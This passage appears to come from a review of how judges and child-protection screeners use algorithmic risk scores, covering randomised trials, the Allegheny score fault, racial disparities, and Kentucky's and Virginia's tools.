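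Comparing the tool alone with the judge alone is harder, because the PSA never decided a case by itself. But it made a recommendation in every case, so the researchers could ask what would have happened if the court had adopted it. In the 943 cases that the judge decided without the PSA, the two agreed 659 times. Both made the same mistakes in those cases, so the mistakes cancel out in the comparison. In another 195 cases, the judge gave a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail, and the court's records show how those defendants behaved. In the remaining 89 cases, the judge set cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond, so we don't know how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond.

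If 155 of the 195 defendants behaved well (an invented figure), the tool would have been wrong about those 155 and right about the other 40, making 115 more errors than the judge. If the 89 defendants whose behaviour is unknown would all have behaved well too, the tool would have been right about them, and the gap would shrink to 26. If they would all have got into trouble, the gap would grow to 204, so the tool does worse than the judge in either case.

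The researchers could narrow the range by using the other half of the trial. Defendants for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond should be similar in both halves. The judge gave a signature bond to 89% of them after seeing the PSA and to 85% without it, so the half with the PSA provides more evidence of how such people behave.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did, with or without the tool. The total error rate for new violent arrests would also have been significantly higher. The method works for any rule that researchers can apply to the case files, so the team also tested a large language model, which did worse than the judge too.

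The result is a verdict on the PSA combined with Dane County's formula. A more lenient formula would have produced fewer false positives from the same scores. The verdict also depends on how bad each error is. The researchers calculate the overall cost of a way of deciding as

cost = false negatives + ℓ × false positives

where ℓ is the harm of a needless cash bail relative to that of a mistaken signature bond. The total error rate sets ℓ at 1. Someone who thought a mistaken signature bond five times as bad would set it at 0.2, and might prefer a harsher rule.

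The definition of an error is also incomplete. If a defendant would miss court whether or not he had to pay, cash bail counts as the correct decision even though it achieves nothing. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and describe their results as an illustration of the method, because the data are interim.

In this court, the unguided judge set needless cash bail less often than the tool would have. That result doesn't support applying to this court the view of James Greiner, a law professor and co-author of the study, that people who are afraid of AI should be "potentially more afraid or skeptical of unguided human decisions" (Harvard Gazette, 2024). It does support studying both, since only a trial that measured the judge's decisions as well as the tool's could have shown the difference.

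### Screening teams in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a tool much like the AFST in one of Colorado's largest counties. Rhema Vaithianathan's group built both tools, which predict the same outcome on the same scale. Most of the Colorado tool's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. Unlike the AFST, the Colorado tool doesn't preselect a decision.

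The county screens most reports in teams of about five, led by a supervisor. If the teacher's report about the hungry boy had arrived there, a team would have met on the next weekday morning, heard the report read aloud and then looked the household up in the tool. For households in the treatment group, the screen showed each child's score, with the highest most prominent. It showed no scores for households in the control group. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and involved 4,681 children and about 170 workers.

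The teams mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, although nobody had to consult it. Investigators did not see it. The tool did not use the new allegation as an input, so the teams always had important information that the score did not reflect. The lay people in Green and Chen's experiments had no such additional information.

Grimon and Mills measured harm from 30 days after the first report, mainly using statewide hospital records rather than the agency's own records. Children in the treatment group had about 0.03 fewer hospital admissions involving an injury than the control group's average of 0.17. That is 21% fewer, though the evidence for this result on its own is weak (p = 0.068).

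The main result is a fall of 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046) in an index that combines six measures, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and visits related to drugs or alcohol. Children whom the agency removed from home during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than other children, so the tool's effect was about a tenth of that gap. The share of children with scores in the worst 1% of the whole sample fell by 60%.

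All six measures moved in the right direction, but the researchers had registered only those measures in advance, not the index or the test of the worst 1%. Most other ways of combining the measures gave similar results, although a simple count of hospital visits gave a weaker one (p = 0.10). The trial detected no effect on repeat reports or removals, and removals were too rare for it to detect even a large change.

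Grimon and Mills estimated a 29% fall in injuries in their January 2025 draft and a 21% fall in the February 2026 version, which leaves out 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool. They also withdrew a highly significant result on group disparities because it came from a software error. Such corrections are a sign of careful work, but they are also a reason to wait for a second trial before relying on the exact size of the effect. The researchers also worked closely with the tool's developers, who supplied the scores and the record of which group each household was in.

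The estimates on disparities are promising but imprecise. In the control group, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be screened in than other children with similar scores. This gap almost disappeared when teams could see the score. However, only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Gaps in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income narrowed by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

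### Where the gain came from

The county screened in about 30% of reports in both groups, and the share hardly varied with the score, whether or not the team could see it. The result therefore did not come from teams investigating more children with high scores. If Grimon and Mills had looked only at how closely decisions tracked the score, they would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

Teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores when they had the tool. The children they screened out after seeing the score later suffered less harm than those they screened out without it (by 0.06 standard deviations, a borderline result). Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children teams screened in with the score, compared with 6% of those they screened in without it. Among children who scored 20 but whom teams screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard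 deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 with it. This difference is also borderline (p = 0.07), but it suggests that seeing the score helped teams judge when a high score didn't call for a visit. The Dane County judge showed no such improvement.

Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising a long history, so workers could concentrate on what had changed. A score of 18 for the boy's household might lead the team to ask whether the hunger was new or the same problem an investigator looked at last spring. Many high-scoring families had recently been visited or already had an open case, so another investigation might have added little. On this account, the workers were judging how much a visit would help, while the tool estimated only the likelihood of removal.

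The teams' notes offer some support. When the score was available, notes were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The changes in wording are modest, though, and notes don't fully record what people were thinking.

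Another possibility is that the score's value mattered little. Seeing any score might have reminded workers to consider the family's history, as might a plain summary of earlier reports. Grimon and Mills can't rule this out. When a temporary fault prevented teams from seeing the score for some treatment families, outcomes were similar to those in the control group. This suggests that showing a score had an effect, but not whether its value mattered. A trial that gave some teams a score and others a written summary could settle the question.

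Grimon and Mills could not directly test whether the county would have done better by following the tool's scores, because the law requires a visit for some allegations whatever the score. They instead used the control group to consider what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm to children whom workers had investigated but whose scores fell below that cutoff. For children above the cutoff whom workers had not investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

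Although the first assumption favours the tool, workers using it still did slightly better than the tool alone at realistic levels of benefit. The difference was not statistically significant, so the abstract's claim that people with the tool would outperform automation is too strong for children's health. The evidence about who would have been investigated is better. Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers chose to investigate without it, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm for those children.

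### Why the results differ

One trial found no benefit and the other found one, but this may be weaker evidence of a difference between courts and child protection than it seems, because the trials' outcomes are too different to compare on one scale. In Dane County, the researchers measured whether the judge correctly anticipated what a defendant would do on a signature bond. In Colorado, they measured whether children came to less harm. The Colorado measure can improve if a team learns to choose families whom a visit will help, even if the team gets no better at predicting which families are in danger.

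The Dane County trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. About 18% of its defendants missed court. If the PSA had cut that share by a fifth, roughly the fall in injuries in Colorado, a trial with 945 cases in each group would, by a simple calculation, have had only slightly more than an even chance of detecting it. For new violent arrests, which involved 5% of defendants, the chance of detecting a cut of one fifth would have been less than one in five. The Colorado trial had more cases, but its main result only just reached statistical significance. Much of the evidence is compatible with a small real benefit in both places, or with none in either.

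If the difference is real, the most plausible reason is that the Colorado tool added more to what people already knew than the PSA did. Most of the PSA's inputs come from a criminal record that a judge can read in a minute or two. The Colorado tool condensed years of records on several people, which workers would otherwise have had to search during a short meeting. The PSA also came with a recommendation that the judge could accept or reject, whereas the Colorado teams got a number and had to work out what it meant for the family. The Colorado workers had also received training, with examples, on why they should not decide by the score alone.

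Teamwork is a less convincing explanation. Colleagues can challenge a careless reading of a score, and Grimon and Mills found that the tool narrowed some disparities more when teams were larger. But they could not show that larger teams reduced harm more, and the county did not assign team size at random. In Skitka's study, which used a very different task, pairs did no better than individuals.

Each trial took place at a single site, and Grimon and Mills describe the Dane County trial as an evaluation of a single judge. A less experienced judge might have gained more from the PSA, and one who trusted it more might have adopted its harsher recommendations. Court records from Kentucky and Virginia cover many more judges, but they do not come from randomised trials.

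Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested a similar tool in another child protection agency. According to Grimon and Mills, team discussions were slightly shorter with the tool and investigation rates changed somewhat, but the pandemic disrupted the trial and it was too small to measure what happened to the children. The researchers also randomised by team and day, so a family reported again could move from one group to the other, which would make any long-term effect harder to detect.

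*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports the newest trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records to help them decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. The score led to more services and more foster care placements for children with the highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened.

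This is a second positive result, but it does not confirm the Colorado explanation, because the Northampton supervisors acted on high scores and the Colorado teams did not. The outcome is also weaker evidence, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting. The extra placements could therefore have directly caused some of the fall in reports, whether or not those children were better off.

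## Screening records from child protection agencies

Few agencies will agree to hide scores from half their staff for a trial, but all of them keep records. When a screener in Allegheny County decides on a report, the county's database stores the score and the decision, and later what investigators and courts did about the family. Researchers have used these records to study tens of thousands of real decisions. Nobody chose at random which screeners saw a score, so researchers need another way to separate the tool's effect from other influences, and a software fault in Allegheny County provided one.

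### When the screen showed the wrong score

The AFST queries the county's databases each time a screener runs it. After the launch in August 2016, some of these queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a household with three earlier reports as if it had none. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still open the databases themselves and read the correct history.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice. They reran the model with corrected inputs and compared the new scores with those the screeners had seen. The two were usually equal or close. Even a score based on the right data may still be a poor guide to the danger a child was in.

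The first version of the AFST displayed the words "mandatory screen-in" when a report scored 18 or more for the risk of removal, although a supervisor could still approve screening it out. Staff screened in 66% of all reports with this flag and 57% of those flagged only because of the fault. The 66% includes these wrongly flagged reports, so the rate for correctly flagged ones must have been above 66%.

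Staff also departed from scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Reports that should have carried the mandatory flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

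This is good evidence that staff did not simply follow the score. If they had, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same screen-in rate, whether the score was right or wrong. The 57% is also less worrying than it sounds, because a wrongly flagged family may have needed a visit for other reasons.

A screener who agreed with the correct score had noticed the family's real history, but had not necessarily judged the danger well, because the screeners and the corrected model drew on the same records. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer one check on the quality of the screeners' judgement. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low, and to only 15% of the others. But investigators could read the history too, so this does not independently confirm that the screeners judged well.

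Once the AFST was in use, the screen-in rate for reports that qualified for the mandatory flag rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool, because the rise began in the month of the launch and they knew of no other change. But if staff investigated these reports equally often whatever the screen showed, the display can't explain all of the rise. Perhaps staff would have screened in the reports with understated scores anyway, or perhaps the three-hour training session that came with the tool made everyone pay more attention to a family's past.

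Staff were also much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared 14,475 reports from the period of the fault, adjusting for the allegations, the ages of the people involved and other details. At the same displayed score, staff were 12 percentage points more likely to screen a report in if the score was too low, but only 4 points less likely if it was too high. Among reports without the mandatory flag, an overstated score made no significant difference.

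Human review did more to protect children whose risk the tool understated than families whose risk it overstated. Staff may have preferred a needless investigation to a missed case. Understated scores may also be easier to spot. A screener who finds three earlier reports in the database and a score of 4 has reason to doubt the score, whereas a long file rarely contains proof that a 17 should have been a 12.

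### New and experienced screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that screeners could correct the scores partly because they had learned the job without the scores. If so, this safeguard would weaken as experienced staff left. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this using 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They divided the 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 seniors had handled at least 300 reports before the AFST was introduced and at least 300 after. The 16 newcomers had started after it was introduced and had handled at least 300. The other 49 were temporary staff.

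For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise of 0.8 percentage points in a senior's chance of screening the report in, and 1.1 percentage points in a newcomer's. Newcomers' decisions therefore tracked the score slightly more closely. The two groups differed more in how often they screened reports in. At a typical score of 13, seniors' estimated chance of doing so was about six percentage points higher than newcomers'.

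Experience is only one possible reason that senior screeners departed from the score more often. Temporary staff had less experience, but their decisions followed the score about as loosely. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex reports to experienced screeners. If the score didn't capture what made those reports complex, seniors would have had good reason to depart from it more often.

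The three groups corrected wrong scores equally well. When the score was too low and there was no mandatory flag, all of them raised their screen-in rate by about 14 or 15 points. This is reassuring for agencies with high staff turnover, since even newcomers who had never done the job without the tool could correct it. But the newcomers worked alongside senior colleagues and may have learned this from them, so an office where nobody had ever worked without a score might do worse.

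The study can't show which group made better decisions, because Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of maltreatment. They state that they examined patterns in decisions and not the quality of those decisions. A newcomer who follows the score more closely may be using it sensibly or trusting it too much.

Their data also show why agreement with a score can be a misleading measure of reliance on it. During the fault, each additional point on the displayed score went with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of an investigation for reports about Black and white children. After the county fixed the fault, which they date to February 2019, the rise was 1.9 percentage points. Screeners may have relied more on the tool once it became more accurate, as sensible users should. But a correct score also matches the files better than a faulty one, so screeners who read the files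 and ignored the score would have agreed with it more too. The county had also switched to the second version of the AFST a few months before the repair.

### Scores shown only in the morning

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a western US county where screening teams could see risk scores in the morning but not in the afternoon because of a limitation in the case management system. The data contain about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child in one report. The tool went live in December 2021. Like the AFST, it rates a child's risk of removal from home within two years on a scale from 1 to 20.

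A supervisor and up to three caseworkers discussed each report for about 15 minutes. They could screen it out, send it for an informal assessment or order a formal investigation, which can put a parent on a state register and bar them from certain jobs. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that having the score led teams to screen in fewer low-risk reports and to send more of those they did screen in for informal assessment. The researchers found no such effect for higher-risk reports.

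The effects were small. With all controls included, having the score available lowered the screen-in rate by about 4 percentage points in the two lowest of the five risk bands, though the estimate for the lowest band was not statistically significant. A separate analysis of whether teams actually used the score found a fall of about 9 points in the second-lowest band. But teams chose when to consult the score, so the cases in which they did may have differed from the others to begin with.

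The result for the investigation track is less stable. In the simplest comparison by risk band, teams that used the score sent 16 percentage points fewer reports in the second-lowest band to formal investigation and 2 points more to informal assessment. With full controls, they sent only about 1 point fewer to formal investigation and about 8 points fewer to informal assessment. If the estimates with full controls are right, most of the families who avoided either response would otherwise have had an informal assessment. The estimates for higher-risk reports also vary. In the second-highest band, the share of reports screened in was about 5 points higher when the score was available, which fits poorly with the conclusion that the score affected only low-risk reports.

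A more basic problem is that the study could not use the difference-in-differences design described in its abstract, as the researchers concede in their discussion of limitations. That design would compare the change in morning decisions after the launch with the change in afternoon decisions, but the county's timestamps from before the launch were too unreliable to show which meetings had taken place in the morning. The main estimates also rest on 6,845 or about 22,800 observations, far fewer than the full 130,000.

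After the tool's launch, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. The researchers adjusted for the type of allegation, the supervisor and other differences, but they could not check how morning and afternoon meetings compared before the launch.

Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the effects were strongest in the early months and then faded, even as teams used the score more. They suggest that workers either learned what they could from the score or came to disregard it. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper gives no month-by-month estimates of the effects, so it is hard to tell how quickly they faded or how certain it is that they did.

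Comparing reports with almost the same predicted probability avoids the problem of mornings and afternoons. The dashboard coloured each score by risk band, so two such reports could appear in different colours. Reports just over the line from orange ("high") to red ("very high") were more likely to be screened in and to get a formal investigation than those just below it. Most of the other colour boundaries made no difference. Some teams therefore seem to have responded to the colour as well as the estimate, although the county had not told them what to do for any colour.

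The study also does not settle whether children were better off. In one comparison, children were about 3 percentage points less likely to be the subject of a new report within two years if the team had used the tool. In another, with a smaller sample, they were about 5 points more likely.

Vaithianathan develops such tools and so has a stake in how these findings are read. The paper argues that a policy based on the score would have predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did, and suggests that agencies could investigate high-risk reports by default unless the team gives reasons not to. The study did not test such a rule. Also, the teams were deciding whether a new allegation met the legal standard for a visit, not predicting removals, and the tool did not take that allegation into account.

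### Two baselines for the racial gap

Two studies of the AFST seem to disagree about whether the tool or its users narrowed the gap between Black and white families. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that screeners investigated Black and white children at more similar rates than the tool alone would have, as if they were correcting a biased tool. (This is a different Cheng from Chouldechova's co-author.) Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps fell after the tool arrived, as if it had reduced the screeners' own bias.

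The two studies answer different questions about screeners who had the AFST. Cheng and colleagues compared them with the tool deciding by itself, and Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with screeners before the tool existed. Cheng and colleagues' figures allow both comparisons.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
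| Human alone (January 2015 to July 2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical, August 2016 to May 2018) | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20.0 |
| Human with tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |

The tool-alone row assumes that the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The county has never used the AFST this way. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the tool's "high" label began there and because it gave an overall screen-in rate close to the real one. A threshold of 15 also produced the second-largest gap among the thresholds they tried from 10 upwards, but the screeners' gap was smaller than the tool's at every threshold.

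They used corrected scores, so the fault doesn't distort this comparison. (They date the end of the fault to December 2017, more than a year earlier than Cheng and Chouldechova do.)

Most of the difference between the tool alone and the screeners came from decisions about Black children. Of all the Black children in the data, screeners screened out 22.3% whom the rule would have investigated and screened in 13.1% whom it would have left alone. For white children, the figures were 17.6% and 19.5%, the latter calculated by subtraction from the totals. Overall, the screeners' investigation rate was 9.2 percentage points lower than the rule's for Black children and 1.9 points higher for white children.

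Compared with the screeners' own earlier decisions, the gap fell by only about a fifth, from 11.3 points to 9.0, because the screen-in rate rose more for white children than for Black children. The county was investigating a larger share of Black children than before, so the gap can shrink while intrusion into Black families' lives increases.

Even that rise is uncertain. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the same county over much of the same period but excluded different reports. They found no change in the overall screen-in rate and a slight fall for Black children. Seemingly technical choices about which reports to count can therefore determine whether a county appears to have become more intrusive.

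Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate larger reductions. According to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, published in September 2023, they found that the gap fell by 46% for investigations, 91% for case openings and 73% for removals within three months. The county calls their study independent, although two of its three authors helped build the tool.

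These results are consistent with a tool that would widen the gap if used alone but helped screeners narrow it. If screeners had averaged their own view with the score, their gap should have been between 11.3 and 20. It was lower than both, so they must have used the score selectively, unless something else changed after 2016. They may, for example, have used it to spot worrying histories in white families they would once have screened out, while discounting high scores that reflected little more than frequent contact with public services.

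The fault makes it harder to blame screeners for the gap that remained. While it lasted, screeners screened in reports about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than reports about white children with the same displayed score. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the displayed score was more likely to be too low for Black children and too high for white children. Once they accounted for this, the difference almost disappeared. A researcher who didn't know about the fault would have blamed screener bias for a disparity that came largely from the software.

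After the repair, the difference at the same score was 5.5 points. Adjusting for the allegations and other details of the report reduced it to 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that screeners were not reacting to race itself. But the allegations come from callers, and if callers describe Black families more harshly, adjusting for what they say will hide that bias.

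### How screeners explained the difference

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors at the county's screening office. Nine of the 13 thought the AFST scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. Black families have more of this contact on average, so a screener who discounts it will narrow the racial gap without thinking about race. One supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome".

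In one case the researchers watched, a judge had asked the county to look into a family after a juvenile court hearing. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve little. In another case, a friend had reported a single mother for drug use and neglect. The score was only 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because the allegation came on top of a recent truancy report, untreated dental problems and the presence of young children. One or two of these would not have been enough.

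Staff differed on whether to take race into account. Four screeners and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on it. Five screeners said they considered it in order to allow for bias in who gets reported. Staff also discussed difficult reports across their desks, and Cheng and colleagues suspect this helped even out individual biases.

These accounts are plausible, but staff gave them three years after the decisions in question, while using a newer version of the tool. The researchers had also shown them figures on the racial gap before asking how they made fair decisions, and people who learn that they did better than a tool can usually think of a reason.

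A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that screeners chose the right families, since choosing families by lottery would produce no gap but would protect children badly. Cheng and colleagues found that the AFST predicted its target outcomes better than the screeners did. They argue that screeners were pursuing other aims, such as a child's immediate safety, and the cases they observed support this. But nobody has measured how well the screeners achieved those aims.

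### The evaluations that the county commissioned

Allegheny County twice commissioned Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the AFST. Their first evaluation, in 2019, had mixed results. According to Cheng and colleagues, the tool increased accuracy for children whom the county screened in and may have slightly reduced it for those it screened out. The racial gap in screening narrowed, but racial differences in accuracy may have grown. The evaluators reported some unfavourable findings about their client's tool, which is some reassurance about their independence.

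The second evaluation compared about 31,000 children reported before the county began using the tool with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. The evaluators also looked at how outcomes changed for abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. If an outcome changes for neglect reports but not for abuse reports, the tool is a more likely cause than an agency-wide change.

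According to Allegheny County's summary, the chance that a neglect report led to an investigation rose by 2 percentage points. Investigations became less likely for children with low scores and substantially more likely for children with high scores. New reports within six months became less common after neglect reports, except in the highest risk group, and more common after abuse reports.

The share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20% after neglect reports and by 18.4% after abuse reports, so the county reasonably attributes most of the fall to other policies. Without the comparison with abuse reports, the fall after neglect reports might suggest that the tool was sending investigators to the wrong families.

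The comparison is less convincing for removals. They fell by a statistically significant amount after neglect reports and by a smaller, insignificant amount after abuse reports, and the county infers from this that the tool may have helped. But a significant result and an insignificant one don't show that the two changes differed, especially as abuse reports make up only about a fifth of the total. The later period also included a year of the pandemic, when schools closed and teachers saw much less of their pupils. The evaluators adjusted for changes over time, but the pandemic may well have affected neglect and abuse reports differently.

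The county reports that the gap between Black and white children shrank by 32% for investigations, 92% for case openings and 100% for removals within six months, but only the figure for case openings was statistically significant. The county nonetheless sees "striking alignment" between this evaluation, the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, and the Colorado trial. It marks Colorado's narrower gap in hospital visits as significant, but in the latest version of that trial the change was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

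The Stanford evaluators also measured a different gap from the one in the table above. They compared Black and white children of the same age, sex and risk band, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared all Black children with all white children. Suppose a county used to investigate 70% of Black families and 50% of white families with a score of 18, and now investigates 80% of both. The gap between families with that score has disappeared, but if Black families are more likely to score 18, the overall gap could be as large as before, or larger.

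### Missing reasons and missing outcomes

A database records what the screen displayed and what the screener decided, but not why. If the hungry boy's household scores 18 and the county investigates, the record looks the same whether the screener trusted the score, feared blame for ignoring it or had already decided during the teacher's call. Interviews can fill in some of these reasons, but only for a few screeners and usually long after the decision.

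It is harder to find out what happened to children whose reports the county screened out. If the county dismisses the teacher's report and nobody calls again, the database will show no further contact, whether the boy's grandmother has moved in and started cooking for him or he has changed schools and is still hungry. Cheng and colleagues faced this problem whenever their hypothetical rule would have led to an investigation of a child whom screeners had left alone. They had to judge the rule by what happened without an investigation, although a visit would have made removal more likely and might have made a new report less likely. The resulting error could favour either the tool or the screeners.

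Records are fuller for investigated children, but the outcomes are ambiguous. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the share of investigated reports for which the county opened a case rose from 18% to 21% after the AFST arrived, and treat this as a sign of better targeting. The county treats a fall in removals as a success, but removals could fall because investigators helped families stay together or because screeners sent investigators to families in less danger. Case openings and removals are also decisions by other officials, who read many of the same records. When a screener's choice leads to either, the screener and those officials have agreed about the family, but they could both be wrong.

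## Court records of judges following and overruling scores

Court records are much like those of child protection agencies, but they have two advantages for researchers. Courts record whether a released defendant misses a hearing, so this outcome does not depend on an investigator's opinion. Many courts also assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The most informative studies come from Kentucky, where judges hear about scores when they set bail, and Virginia, where they see them at sentencing. Another study evaluates individual bail judges' decisions to override scores.

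### Kentucky's recommendation

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the points table that took effect in March 2011, which has 12 yes-or-no questions. Under this table, the 22-year-old shoplifter from the earlier example would get 7 points if another charge was pending, 2 for the hearing he missed, 2 if staff could not verify that he had lived locally for the past year, and 1 if they could not verify how he supported himself. With all four, his total would be 12, in the moderate band of 6 to 13. An earlier misdemeanour conviction would add 2 points and make him high risk.

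A pretrial officer then phoned a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but did not give the points. In June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, required the call to include the risk level. It also recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, and the words "flight risk" were enough.

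The legislature was asking judges to release many more defendants without money bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that 90% of cases fell in the low or moderate bands, whereas judges had previously asked for no money in only 32% of cases. A threshold that matched the judges' existing practice would have recommended release without money bail only for scores below 4, not below 14. Money bail can keep a defendant in jail until trial. McKay describes a man whom Kentucky police arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. He could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

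Megan Stevenson, a law professor, evaluated Kentucky's 2011 law in a 2018 study. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, and by more among low- and moderate-risk defendants. But by the start of 2016, more than half of the gain had disappeared. Stevenson attributed this to judges "going back to their prior ways." Kentucky also replaced its points table in July 2013, so the later part of the decline happened under a different tool.

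The early rise also makes the law look more effective at keeping people out of jail than it was. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, calculate that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, probably in part because some people who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. The median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the recommendation in nearly two-thirds of the cases where it applied.

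### A recommendation without new information

The law created an unusual opportunity to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of advice on how to act on it. Officers calculated risk levels the same way before and after June 2011, and only the recommendation was new.

Albright starts from the costs that a judge faces. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If the judge sets bail that a harmless defendant can't pay, nobody will ever know that he would have behaved well. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

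P(jail) × cost of jailing < P(misconduct) × cost of blame

Suppose defendants have a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail, and the judge gives blame for misconduct (a missed court date or a rearrest) four times the weight of jailing someone. The judge will then set money bail for anyone whose risk of misconduct without it is above 12.5%. If the judge can point to a recommendation from the legislature, and this halves the weight of the blame, the cutoff rises to 25%. A defendant with a 20% risk will now go home without paying, although the judge's estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

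After the new recommendation was introduced, decisions not to require money became about 50% more common in low- and moderate-risk cases, relative to the change in high-risk cases. This fits better with recommendations reducing blame for judges, which should make them more lenient in low- and moderate-risk cases but not in high-risk ones, than with recommendations only informing judges about risk. Judges already had access to the risk levels, so if recommendations only informed them, the new one should have made no difference.

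Some judges may not have asked for the risk level before the law required officers to mention it, so the law may have given them new information as well as new advice. To estimate how common this was, Albright compared defendants just above and below the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. If judges had been deciding without the levels, the difference in how they treated these two groups should have grown sharply after the law took effect. From the size of the change, Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone made decisions without money bail 30% to 40% more common among defendants near the cutoff for high risk.

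A simpler check leads to the same conclusion. Some people charged with misdemeanours had no risk factors, so a judge had little need of a tool to see that they were low risk. The share of these cases decided without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that advice can change decisions without changing anyone's beliefs about risk, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. The law also made clear to judges what the legislature wanted, and some may have complied for that reason. Others may have found it easier to accept the default than to give even a two-word reason against it. Albright's data cannot distinguish between these motives. Because the data end in June 2013, they also can't show whether the effect lasted, and Stevenson's later figures suggest that much of it did not.

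### Black and white defendants with the same score

Albright also examined whether judges departed from the recommendation equally often for Black and white defendants. Before the law, judges released low- and moderate-risk defendants of both groups without money bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference of about 8 points is statistically significant after adjusting for the exact score, charge, judge and county. Among high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation, there was no consistent racial gap before or after the law.

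If judges had followed the recommendation every time, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came from how judges used the recommendation, not from the scores. An audit of the tool alone would have found only the 3.3-point gap.

This does not prove that individual judges treated Black defendants more harshly. Judges in mostly white counties may have adopted the recommendation more readily than judges in Louisville, in which case white defendants would have gained more across the state even if every judge treated both groups alike. Adjusting for the county removes permanent differences between counties but not differences in how they responded to the law. The estimates come from earlier drafts, and the abstract and introduction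 of the 2025 paper don't mention them, so they are less settled than the main result.

### Virginia's sentencing tool

In 2003, Virginia introduced a sentencing tool meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. For people with low scores, it recommended diversion, meaning a punishment such as probation instead of incarceration. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019; final version published in a journal in 2024) found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower ones. It found no robust evidence that these changes reduced reoffending.

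Diversion did not rise overall either. *Roadblock to Reform* gives the rate among eligible offenders as 34% before the tool went statewide and 33% after. If judges had followed every recommendation, the rate could have risen by up to a quarter. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion. In *Judging Risk*, a study of the same state, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan found that judges' use of the tool varied widely, although other states had seen it as a model.

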